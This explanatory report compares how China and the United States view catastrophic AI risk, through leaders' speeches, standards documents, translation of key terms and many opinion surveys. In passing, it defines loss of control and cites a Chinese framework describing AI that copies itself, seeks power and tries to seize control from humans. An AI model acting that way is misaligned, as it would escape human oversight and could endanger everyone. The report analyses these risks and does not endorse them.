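# Chinese and US attitudes to catastrophic AI risk: what the evidence shows about governments, experts and the public

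## What is being compared, and what would count as a difference?

China and the United States are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some scientists in both countries warn that future AI systems could kill huge numbers of people or escape human control. Whether the two countries take that warning equally seriously matters for any deal between them. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) called "mutual recognition of a common threat" a prerequisite even for narrow technical cooperation. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

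The evidence on how much China cares about an AI disaster seems mixed. In international polls, people in China are among the most favourable to AI anywhere, and Torre News' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reported high optimism among the country's policymakers too. But in July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, told the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that the speed of AI calls for constantly refined "measures to forestall loss of control", according to the official English text of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). Xi had spoken to the country's scientists nine days earlier, and *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, interpreted his tone on AI as having shifted from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

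A cheerful public and a wary leader can easily coexist, partly because the polls and the speeches are about different things.

### Catastrophe and everyday harm

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People could cause such a catastrophe by misusing AI. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, gives the example of AI helping non-experts to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The danger could also come from the system's own behaviour, as in loss of control (in Chinese *shikong*, 失控), where AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot correct.

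The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts worked on, defines loss of control as a situation in which regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Some experts think loss of control could plausibly cause human extinction. Others think AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has almost the same definition, and describes early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are "an imminent concern".

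*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares definitions of loss of control from across the literature and finds them too varied to yield a common one. For instance, a group of Chinese and Western scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025 included "catastrophic and existential risks" in their definition, whereas other definitions don't specify how severe the harm must be.

Chinese official texts use "loss of control" even more loosely. In the official English of TC260's 2024 framework, the phrase appears in a passage about AI in finance, energy and self-driving cars, where it means a malfunction or the result of an attack. The framework describes runaway AI two pages later, as a risk that AI might copy itself, seek power and try "to seize control from humans". The 2025 version also warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is a worry about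 terrorists. Counting how often the phrase appears in Chinese documents would therefore overstate the interest in rogue AI. The word "controllable" is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, points out that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

Most arguments about AI catastrophe concern either frontier AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AGI means AI that matches people across the full range of mental work.

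Job loss, fraud and deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video of real people) can ruin lives, but they are separate from catastrophic risk because they don't threaten humanity's survival or its control of its own future. These everyday harms can cause a lot of anxiety on their own. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes fears of losing jobs to AI that have "shot up" in China over two years, among ordinary people and apparently senior officials as well. A survey that asks people whether AI worries them will pick up those fears, and the answers won't show whether respondents were thinking of jobs or of extinction.

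### Liking AI, fearing it, and paying to prevent the worst

Three attitudes get run together under the heading of "concern about AI".

One is the judgement that AI does more good than harm. Pollsters measure it with a net-benefit question, which asks whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks or drawbacks. A shopkeeper who finds a chatbot useful for writing advertisements will probably answer yes. Xi's description of AI as "a new engine of world economic growth" also falls into this category.

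People can believe that AI could cause a disaster whatever they feel about the technology, and without thinking the danger is urgent. Gao Wen, who heads a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a 2021 paper on AGI that improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities. He and his co-authors argued that without enough countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". But Sheehan also records that Gao told the 2024 WAIC that AGI was a distant possibility.

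Ranking prevention above other aims means being willing to give something up for it. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reported that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and other top laboratories want Washington to help pace the AI race. Asking for limits on their own industry is better evidence of their priorities than expressing general worry would be.

Asking whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks can be a poor way to measure fear of catastrophe. Suppose one respondent puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent but expects enormous gains otherwise. She may well say that the benefits outweigh the risks. Another thinks the catastrophe talk is science fiction but expects to lose his job to a chatbot, so he says that the risks outweigh the benefits. A reader of the published results would take him to be the one who fears AI, although only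 she thinks it could end in disaster.

One person can hold all three attitudes. An engineer at one of those American laboratories can expect AI to cure diseases, think it might kill everyone, and want a slower race for that reason. Governments can hold all three as well, but it is hard to see how they rank them. In the Chinese text of his WAIC speech, Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and safety (发展和安全并重). In the official English version, China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", with no mention of equal weight. The ranking is also hard to see in TC260's 2024 framework. Its opening principles include equal emphasis on development and security, then "Prioritize the innovative development of AI", and then the prevention of risk as "the starting point and ultimate goal".

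A government's actions are a better guide to its attitude than its words. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) judged that China weighed development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces a cycle since 2017 in which the weight Beijing gives to growth and control has shifted with its view of its own technological and economic position, so evidence from a single year could be misleading.

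People in the two countries would differ in how much they fear a catastrophe if they gave different answers to the same question about it. The two sides would differ in how much priority they give to preventing one if they accepted different sacrifices to do so, such as a delayed model or a rule that their own companies dislike. A gap on the net-benefit question doesn't show either kind of difference.

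### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists often use "safety" for preventing harm that a system causes by accident or through its own behaviour, and "security" for protection against attackers. *Anquan* also covers political security, the protection of Party rule and its ideology.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and translators of Xi's WAIC speech chose differently. Xi asked how *anquan* can be guaranteed when algorithms take part in decisions (安全如何保障). The official English is "How to ensure security", while an unofficial translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), has "how is safety to be guaranteed". Both are correct, but an American reader may associate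 "security" with hackers and spies, and "safety" with a machine that nobody can switch off. Elsewhere in the speech, the official translators rendered the same word as "secure", and once as "safety and security".

An English translation that has Chinese officials talking about "AI safety" proves little until we know what they meant by the term. Sheehan argues that its meaning began to change around 2024. For years, senior leaders had called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", which in context meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, required "safety/security evaluations" of algorithms in its first AI rules. These were checks for politically sensitive content and for violations of citizens' economic and social rights.

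In July 2024, the Party published the decision of its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy roughly every five years. The official English translation calls for the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal version, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds much firmer. His main evidence that "safety" has a new meaning here is the clause's placement in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosafety. AI-generated content gets a brief mention in a separate section. In an interview with Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Sheehan said that no Party document at this level had referred to AI safety in this sense before. He excludes deepfakes from this meaning and considers them a compliance matter for the CAC.

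This is a reasonable inference, but it depends heavily on where one clause appears. Sheehan himself found the follow-up documents mixed. An official explainer covered employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". Only an opinion piece in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, clearly referred to the dangers of frontier models.

Writing for the China Media Project in 2025, Colville doubted that the two countries now mean the same thing by "safety". He looked at AI safety standards that the CAC had released that March, which require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and guard against 31 risks. The list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as "undermining national unity and social stability". Some of the Chinese companies that had signed an AI safety pledge a few months earlier helped draft the standards. Colville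 concluded that "safety" in China still puts the Party's political security first.

Sheehan and Colville both seem to be right about the texts they discuss, but those texts come from different levels of the system.

The Third Plenum decision sets a direction for the whole state, while the CAC's standards specify what a company must do before it launches a chatbot. Some Chinese writers combine the meanings. China Daily (2025) quoted Wang Yingchun of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory describing TC260's updated framework as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

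### Who speaks for each country, and with what force

In China, the Party leadership (Xi, the Politburo and the Central Committee) sets the direction. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into plans such as AI Plus, the August 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy and society. The CAC writes and enforces rules, and TC260 drafts standards under its guidance. Lower-level bodies include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that also tests AI models, and state-backed laboratories such as the one in Shanghai.

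The main American voices are the White House, Congress, the Commerce Department and the companies. The Commerce Department administers export controls on advanced chips and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

Sheehan notes that technology executives often dominate the American debate about AI, whereas in China senior academics have more influence and business leaders have less freedom or desire to shape public debate. If a Chinese chief executive says nothing about AI risk, that is therefore weak evidence of indifference. Warnings from American chief executives also shouldn't be treated as US policy.

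The documents differ in force as well:

| Type of document | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | No direct legal force, but officials and companies treat it as guidance | No direct legal force; an executive order binds federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it |
| Plan | Party decisions and State Council plans set tasks for ministries and local governments | A White House plan steers agencies, but Congress controls their budgets |
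| Standard or framework | Often voluntary at first; regulators can make compliance a condition of doing business | Usually voluntary, unless a law, regulation or contract requires it |
| Regulation or law | CAC regulations bind companies; the national legislature passes laws | Congress passes laws, agencies write regulations under them, and courts can strike down either |

A speech by Xi carries more weight than the table might suggest. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, also writing for DigiChina, described the speeches at WAIC as policy guidance that companies will interpret and may benefit from following. But it is risky to conclude much from one sentence. The summary in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, keeps the line about AI staying under human control but omits the one about preventing loss of control.

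TC260's framework is not binding, and in that respect Sheehan and Singer compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But they expect the Chinese system to turn guidance into binding rules much faster. TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry out its first framework four months after releasing it, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the second version sorts AI risks into five levels, up to "extremely serious", and that TC260 has already invited experts to help write a national standard on grading.

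Even binding rules need careful interpretation, because they may not be enforced consistently. Sheehan told Colville that Chinese regulators tend to "throw a lot down on paper" and then enforce it selectively. A strict Chinese rule that nobody enforces may reveal less about priorities than a voluntary American test that companies actually run. Comparing a speech by Xi with a law from Congress would mostly show how the two political systems differ.

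## Are people in China more favourable to AI than Americans?

People in China are much more favourable to AI than Americans. Every survey that asked both publics the same questions found this. On whether AI is a net benefit, the gap is about 34 to 45 percentage points and has barely changed since 2022. The gap is much smaller on questions about particular risks.

### The 47-country study

The most detailed comparison is by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. They work at the University of Melbourne, which funded the study with the accounting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 they surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, with 1,001 to 1,098 in each. The Chinese respondents all came from the mainland. The survey company Dynata recruited all the respondents from people who had signed up to answer online surveys.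 Professional translators put the questions into each language, and different translators put them back into English as a check.

Respondents compared the benefits of AI with the risks for them personally. In China, 69% said the benefits outweighed the risks, against 35% in the US. These percentages combine three answers, from "slightly" to "strongly" outweighing, and count them equally. The difference is less dramatic in the averages. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, China averaged a little over 5 and the US 3.7. The average Chinese answer was therefore that the benefits slightly outweighed the risks, while the average American answer was just on the risk side of neutral.

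The American figure also doesn't mean that the other 65% think AI does more harm than good. Respondents could answer that the benefits and risks were balanced, and fewer than half in every country said that the risks were greater.

Most of the gap arises because people in China are unusually favourable to AI, even for an emerging economy. On average, 50% of people in emerging economies, including China, said that the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 38% in advanced economies. The US was 3 points below the average for its group, while China was 19 points above the average for its own. Only Nigeria, at 74%, was more favourable than China.

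The gap in trust is a bit narrower. Gillespie and colleagues counted people as trusting AI if they were willing to rely on its output and share information with it. By this measure, 68% trusted AI in China and 41% in the US. In every country, people had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety and ethics, so probably much of this trust is confidence that AI works.

AI use was 89% in China and 53% in the US. The researchers used a broad definition, counting anyone who deliberately used an AI tool at least every few months, so the 89% is not evidence of heavy use in China.

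Over 80% of Chinese respondents were at least moderately optimistic and excited about AI, but 43% were at least moderately worried. China was one of only three of the 47 countries where fewer than half of respondents were worried to that degree.

The two publics are closer together on specific dangers. Gillespie and colleagues asked people how concerned they were about each of 13 possible harms, such as hacking, misinformation and job loss. Overall, 67% in China reported moderate or high concern, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Job loss was their main worry, or tied for it, whereas in most countries people worried most about hacking or losing human contact. On a five-point scale of concern, China averaged 3.1 and the US 3.4. On a matching scale for expected benefits, China averaged 3.7 and the US 3.1, a gap about twice as large. China's lead on the net-benefit question therefore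 seems to come more from high expectations of benefit than from a lack of concern.

In China, 69% of respondents also thought that existing laws and safeguards for AI were adequate, against 29% in the US. Some 49% of Chinese respondents said they knew of a law or policy on AI in their country, the highest share of any country surveyed, compared with under 17% of Americans. People who think AI is dangerous may still say that its benefits outweigh its risks if they believe the government has it under control, so the net-benefit result doesn't show that Chinese respondents see no danger.

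### Ipsos, and the same numbers under Stanford's name

The other main source is the AI Monitor, a survey the polling company Ipsos has run every year since 2022. Ipsos asks people whether they agree with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Separate statements cover whether such products make the respondent "nervous" or "excited".

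*The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (Sajadieh, Fattorini and colleagues, 2026), a yearly review of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that over 85% of people in China, and under 45% in the US, see more benefit than harm in AI. Its opinion chapter, Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), attributes these figures to an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted between 21 March and 4 April 2025. According to a footnote, Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for that year, and they may not appear in Ipsos' own published reports. Readers who can't find China in the Ipsos report might therefore mistake Stanford's figure for a separate finding, but citing both would count the same survey twice.

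The chapter also reuses the Melbourne–KPMG data on trust and use at work, so it isn't independent evidence there either. In those data, workers in emerging economies use AI the most, but Stanford HAI points out that other data on whole populations show the reverse, with adoption rising with a country's income per person. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a summary of the AI Index, puts adoption of generative AI in the US at 28.3% of people, about half the 53% that Gillespie and colleagues found for AI tools of any kind. The definitions differ, but survey results on AI use clearly depend a lot on who answers and what counts as use.

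In 2025, people in China and Indonesia were more likely than those in any other country surveyed to say that AI products made them excited, and fewer than half in each country said that the products made them nervous. North American and European countries mostly showed the opposite pattern. However, nervousness and positive views of AI can rise together. Worldwide, the share who were nervous rose to 52% in 2025, while the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59%.

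In China, 78% of respondents thought AI would cut the time it takes them to get things done, compared with 56% worldwide. In the US, 33% expected AI to make their jobs better, below the global average of 40%.

Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that, among the 32 countries in the 2026 edition of the survey, Americans were the most likely to think that AI would make their country's economy worse. They were also more pessimistic than most about jobs and online disinformation. Ipsos found that people in Canada, Australia and Great Britain, like Americans, are more nervous and less excited about AI. The Melbourne–KPMG survey is consistent with this, with only 32% of Canadians and 30% of Australians saying that the benefits outweighed the risks. On that question, China differs slightly more from either country than it does from the US.

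### Edelman's wider gap

The widest gap comes from the Trust Barometer, a regular survey by the public relations firm Edelman. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese*, quotes it as showing that 87% of people in China trust AI, compared with 32% of Americans. This 55-point gap is twice the size of the Melbourne–KPMG gap in trust. The figures deserve less weight because Wei, a former correspondent for the state broadcaster China Central Television, quotes them in an opinion column without the question wording or sample size. "Trust" is also a vague word, and some people may trust AI in general but hesitate to give it their personal data, which was part of what Gillespie and colleagues asked about.

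| Source | What respondents reported | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | Benefits outweigh risks | 69% | 35% |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | Willing to trust AI | 68% | 41% |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | Use AI at least every few months | 89% | 53% |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | Existing rules are adequate | 69% | 29% |
| Ipsos, 2025, in Stanford HAI | More benefits than drawbacks | over 85% | under 45% |
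| Edelman, quoted by Wei | Trust AI | 87% | 32% |

### Has the gap grown since 2022?

People in China are much more likely than Americans to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI. In Ipsos surveys reported in earlier editions of the AI Index, the share who did so rose from 78% in 2022 to 83% in 2024 in China, and from 35% to 39% in the US. The gap therefore barely changed, from 43 points to 44. By 2025 the Chinese figure was 9 points above its 2022 level, according to Stanford HAI.

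The Melbourne–KPMG surveys found attitudes to AI becoming less favourable in both countries, whereas Ipsos found them becoming more favourable. The Melbourne–KPMG team had surveyed 17 countries, including China and the US, in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Over the next two years, the average answer to the net-benefit question fell from 5.4 to 5.2 in China and from 4.0 to 3.7 in the US, on a seven-point scale. It isn't clear why the two sets of results differ, but Ipsos asks about "products and services", which may lead people to think of things they already use and like. The gap between China and the US in the Melbourne–KPMG data grew from 1.4 to 1.5 points, which could be due to rounding.

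Average worry about AI, however, was the same in both countries in 2022, at 2.6 on a five-point scale. By 2024 it had risen to 3.0 in the US and fallen to 2.4 in China, the only one of the 17 countries where it fell. Americans became more worried even as more of them gained experience with AI. The share of employees who used AI at work rose from 37% to 66% in the US over the same period, and from 89% to 93% in China.

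This is the best evidence that the two publics' attitudes have diverged, but it comes from surveys at only two points in time, with different respondents each time. Gillespie and colleagues therefore present their comparison with 2022 as a general trend.

### How negative are Americans?

American polling on AI extends into late 2026. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), written for the research site Our World in Data, compares five of these polls. It includes only surveys that recruit people at random, either by dialling random phone numbers or mostly by writing to random addresses, and excludes polls that anyone can sign up for. All five found more Americans negative than positive about AI.

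The size of the negative majority depends heavily on the answers on offer:

- The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 about the growing use of AI in daily life. It found 52% "more concerned than excited" and 9% more excited than concerned, with 37% in between.
- Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,270 adults in May, and again only 9% chose the positive answer.
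- Quinnipiac University phoned 1,397 adults in March. In that poll 55% expected AI to do more harm and 34% more good.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, also found more negative than positive views.
- Ipsos asked 2,545 adults in October, for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, whether AI was good or bad for society. "Extremely bad" got 17% and "extremely good" got 2%.

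The share of Americans who are "positive about AI" can be 9% or 34% in the same year, depending mostly on whether the pollster offers a middle answer. Comparing Pew's 9% with the Chinese figure from Ipsos would therefore produce a meaningless gap of more than 75 points.

When Pew first asked the question in 2021, about two Americans were more concerned than excited for every one who was more excited. By 2026 the ratio was over five to one. Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but that seems unlikely to account for so large a shift. Gillespie and colleagues also found that worry had grown. The rise in concern is harder to reconcile with the Ipsos trend, unless many Americans have come to find AI products useful while disliking the direction AI is taking.

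Concern about AI is common in both US parties. Pew found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a similar result from an October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC. In that poll, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. A question about pace is more relevant to policy than one about feelings, although a person might want AI to slow down only to keep her job.

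Asking Pew's question in China would help a lot, but there is no sign that Pew's survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, run between February and June 2026, included China. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports what people elsewhere think of China as a regulator of AI, and gives no results from people in China. Across the countries surveyed, the median share who were more worried than excited was 37%, with 41% feeling both equally. In Pew's domestic survey, 52% of Americans were more worried than excited, well above the international median.

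### Young people

In the Melbourne–KPMG results, the differences between countries remained after Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education. Age could otherwise have explained part of the gap between China and the US, because younger people across all countries trusted and used AI more. The Chinese respondents were 42 years old on average, and the Americans were 50.

Young people can be keen on AI and still worry about work. The News International reported that, in Pew's 37-country survey, adults under 35 in countries as different as Canada, France, India and Indonesia were more afraid than older adults of AI taking jobs.

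Wei argues that young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese, citing a 2025 Harvard poll in which 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI threatened their job prospects. In a Gallup survey, 48% of "Gen Z" workers (roughly, those born after the mid-1990s) thought AI's risks in the workplace outweighed its benefits, up 11 points in a year.

Wei's evidence about young Chinese people is much weaker. Wei cites a survey of more than 7,000 people, over 54% of whom used AI, and reports that the share of Chinese respondents worried about losing jobs to AI fell from 60.5% to 39.4% in a year. The most common worry, at 45.8%, was that relying too much on AI would erode people's abilities. But Wei doesn't give separate figures for the young, so the column compares young Americans with Chinese people in general, using different questions from different pollsters. Wei may still be right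 about the young, but these figures aren't enough to show it.

The reported drop in job fears is also odd, because Sheehan said such fears had shot up in China over two years. One account may be wrong, or the mood may have changed after the survey.

### What the respondents were thinking about

Most respondents to the Melbourne–KPMG net-benefit question were answering about a particular type or use of AI, not AI as a whole. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four versions, on generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI systems in general. Respondents read a description of their version before answering. Those given the healthcare version read that such systems help doctors diagnose diseases like cancer, then weighed the benefits against the risks. They were probably not thinking about human extinction when they answered.

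The 13 harms that the researchers asked about did not include extinction either. The closest were "system failure" and "manipulation or harmful use", but a respondent could tick either while thinking of a crashed website or a scam.

The other pollsters also asked about everyday AI. Ipsos asks about products and services, and Pew about AI in daily life. These questions are good measures of whether people like AI, trust it and expect to gain from it, and people in China are far more positive than Americans on all three. None of the questions compared here is about how likely an AI catastrophe is, or what people would give up to prevent one.

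## Do people in China worry less about an AI catastrophe?

Perhaps they do, but very few surveys have asked them. Most of the direct evidence comes from two surveys, neither of them representative of the Chinese public. In a 2024 survey of 1,028 students at China's two most prestigious universities, 17% agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat. In a 2021 survey of 1,032 people, more than a quarter of whom worked in AI, 68% said that AI at or above human level would put human existence at risk.

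Some large international polls leave out China. GZERO Media (2026) described a June 2026 survey by the British firm Public First, in which just over a third of more than 18,000 people ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. The survey covered 15 countries, including the US, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, but not China.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

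For *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University over three days in April 2024. They recruited the students through "Treehole", an online platform at each university that only current students can use. Each respondent received a random payment of 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) through the messaging app WeChat, and their accounts also helped to exclude bots and repeat answers.

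Corvino and Li chose these universities because many of their graduates will have influential careers. They warn against extending the results to the rest of China. The students also chose whether to take part, so they may not be typical of their own universities. About 60% were men, which matched the researchers' best guess at the true proportion.

Most of the questions came from American polls, especially one by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Some terms were hard to translate: Chinese has no natural literal equivalent of "transformative AI", for example, so Corvino and Li used "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能). That may have led students to think of today's best chatbots instead of a future system that transforms society.

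The students were about as positive as Chinese respondents in the net-benefit polls, with 80% agreeing that AI would do more good than harm and 7.5% disagreeing. Half thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans. While 17% agreed that AI could threaten humanity, 64% disagreed and 19% were neutral or unsure. The published question is about how "worried" students were, but the results are for agreement that such a threat was possible, so it is unclear whether the 17% measures worry or belief.

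Even so, some 85% of the students agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 6% disagreed. (The summary at the top of the article misprints the 85% figure as 31%.) Fewer, 35%, supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 43% opposed it.

Corvino and Li also asked students whether AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. They took the 60.7% who disagreed to mean that students consider cooperation necessary. Most of those students probably do, but a student who expects AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments do would also have disagreed.

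### Last among extinction threats, third among worries about AI

When the students ranked the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

In a separate question, students ranked the AI risks that concerned them most. Existential risk came third on total score, behind surveillance and misinformation, and ahead of political tension, wealth inequality and bias.

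These two results are compatible because AI extinction appeared alongside different risks in each list. Suppose a student thinks nuclear war has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity, each of the other causes has a 2% chance, and AI has a 1% chance. She ranks AI last. When she then ranks things that could go wrong with AI, she puts existential risk near the top. She is almost certain that some hiring software will be biased, but a 1% chance of everyone dying bothers her more.

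Neither ranking shows how worried a student is about AI extinction, because she has to put it somewhere on the list whether she finds the idea absurd or frightening.

Existential risk ranked higher when Corvino and Li counted only first choices. It came second to surveillance, which 27% of students put first. Misinformation had fewer first choices than existential risk but a higher total score, probably because some students made extinction their top concern while many others placed it well down the list.

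Translation could matter here too. According to the SOAS China Institute's *Existential Risk* (2025), the usual Chinese term for existential risk is *shengcun fengxian* (生存风险), literally "survival risk". *Shengcun* can also refer to making ends meet, so respondents who saw the phrase without an explanation might have thought of their own livelihoods.

### Zeng Yi's surveys

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the 2021 survey, which ran between May and July, before ChatGPT existed. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and founded the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing. He and Sun posted the survey publicly and shared it through WeChat, including among their contacts. About 38% of the respondents worked outside AI, the sciences and the humanities.

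Zeng and Sun asked about "strong AI", which they defined as AI that matches humans in every respect or surpasses them. Of their respondents, 68% thought it posed an existential risk, and 77% thought people should develop it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both views. About 69% also believed that strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans.

When respondents described the risks in their own words, the problem they raised most often was that strong AI would be uncontrollable. Some also mentioned machines enslaving or destroying humanity. This is rare evidence of people in China raising loss of control without a pollster suggesting it, although Zeng and Sun had already prompted them to think about superintelligence.

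The students' 17% and this 68% contradict each other less than they seem to. Zeng and Sun asked people to imagine AI at least as capable as a human, whereas half the students didn't agree that AI would ever surpass human intelligence. A person can also say that strong AI "poses a risk" while thinking the risk is small, or that strong AI is a century away.

Zeng and his colleagues ran another online survey in the days after the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its March 2023 open letter. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. According to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), 33% of the 566 respondents supported that pause or a broader one, 31% opposed it and 30% thought it wouldn't work. People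 can doubt that a pause would work and still worry about AI, so opposition to one doesn't necessarily show a lack of concern.

In the same survey, 91% said that every large AI model used in services to society should have to follow an ethics, safety and governance framework, but they could have been thinking of privacy or fraud. Only some supporters of a pause mentioned threats to human existence, and only in the comments.

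### Harm short of extinction

In the 2019 World Risk Poll, conducted for the safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, Gallup asked people whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute analysed the answers from 142 countries. The Next Web reported that 9% of people in China expected mostly harm, compared with 47% in North America.

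So the gap was large before ChatGPT's release. The next round, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), found that 57% of people in Eastern Asia expected AI mostly to help and 13% expected it mostly to harm, compared with 39% and 28% worldwide.

But this is really a net-benefit question with a 20-year horizon, so it is a poor measure of how much people fear a catastrophe.

There is a little evidence about misuse. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares respondents in China and Germany. Every Chinese respondent who rated criminal misuse of AI gave it the highest possible risk rating, which suggests that few people rated each statement. They may also have been thinking of scams rather than biological weapons. The Chinese respondents rated AI surpassing human intelligence as moderately risky, about the same as AI supervising people's private lives.

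### How Americans' answers depend on the question

In the US, the share of people who appear to fear an AI catastrophe can be 73%, 27% or 16%, depending on the poll.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported the highest of these figures. It found 38% of Americans very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a similar result that month, with about two-thirds of respondents seeing a moderate risk.

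Fewer people say that extinction is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

AI ranks even lower when people have to choose among threats. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans in August 2025 to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Robots or AI were picked by 16%, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change and 26% for a pandemic.

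Some of the difference could be due to timing, because American fears have grown. YouGov found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose during 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that since 2023 the share has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. But question wording also has a large effect, as polls from a single year show.

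In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults online. Only 4% named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, the lowest share for any of the five specific threats listed, while 42% named nuclear war. But 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In a YouGov poll from around the same time that did not specify a time limit, 44% said extinction from AI was at least somewhat likely.

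"Concerned" is the vaguest of the terms. As Rethink Priorities pointed out, respondents might use it to say how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. In 2023, 62% of Americans told YouGov that an "act of God" was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Quinnipiac's question was even easier to say yes to, because it asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could truthfully say they are somewhat concerned. The 73% supports Roser's conclusion that most Americans believe there is a risk, but it doesn't show that they expect a disaster.

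Asking about AI extinction may also lead people who never think about it to express concern. To see how much AI was on people's minds, Rethink Priorities asked how much they worried about its negative effects in daily life, and 72% said only a little or not at all. Similarly, in Jain's poll, 6% of voters listed AI among their top two issues, and a quarter thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI as an important issue.

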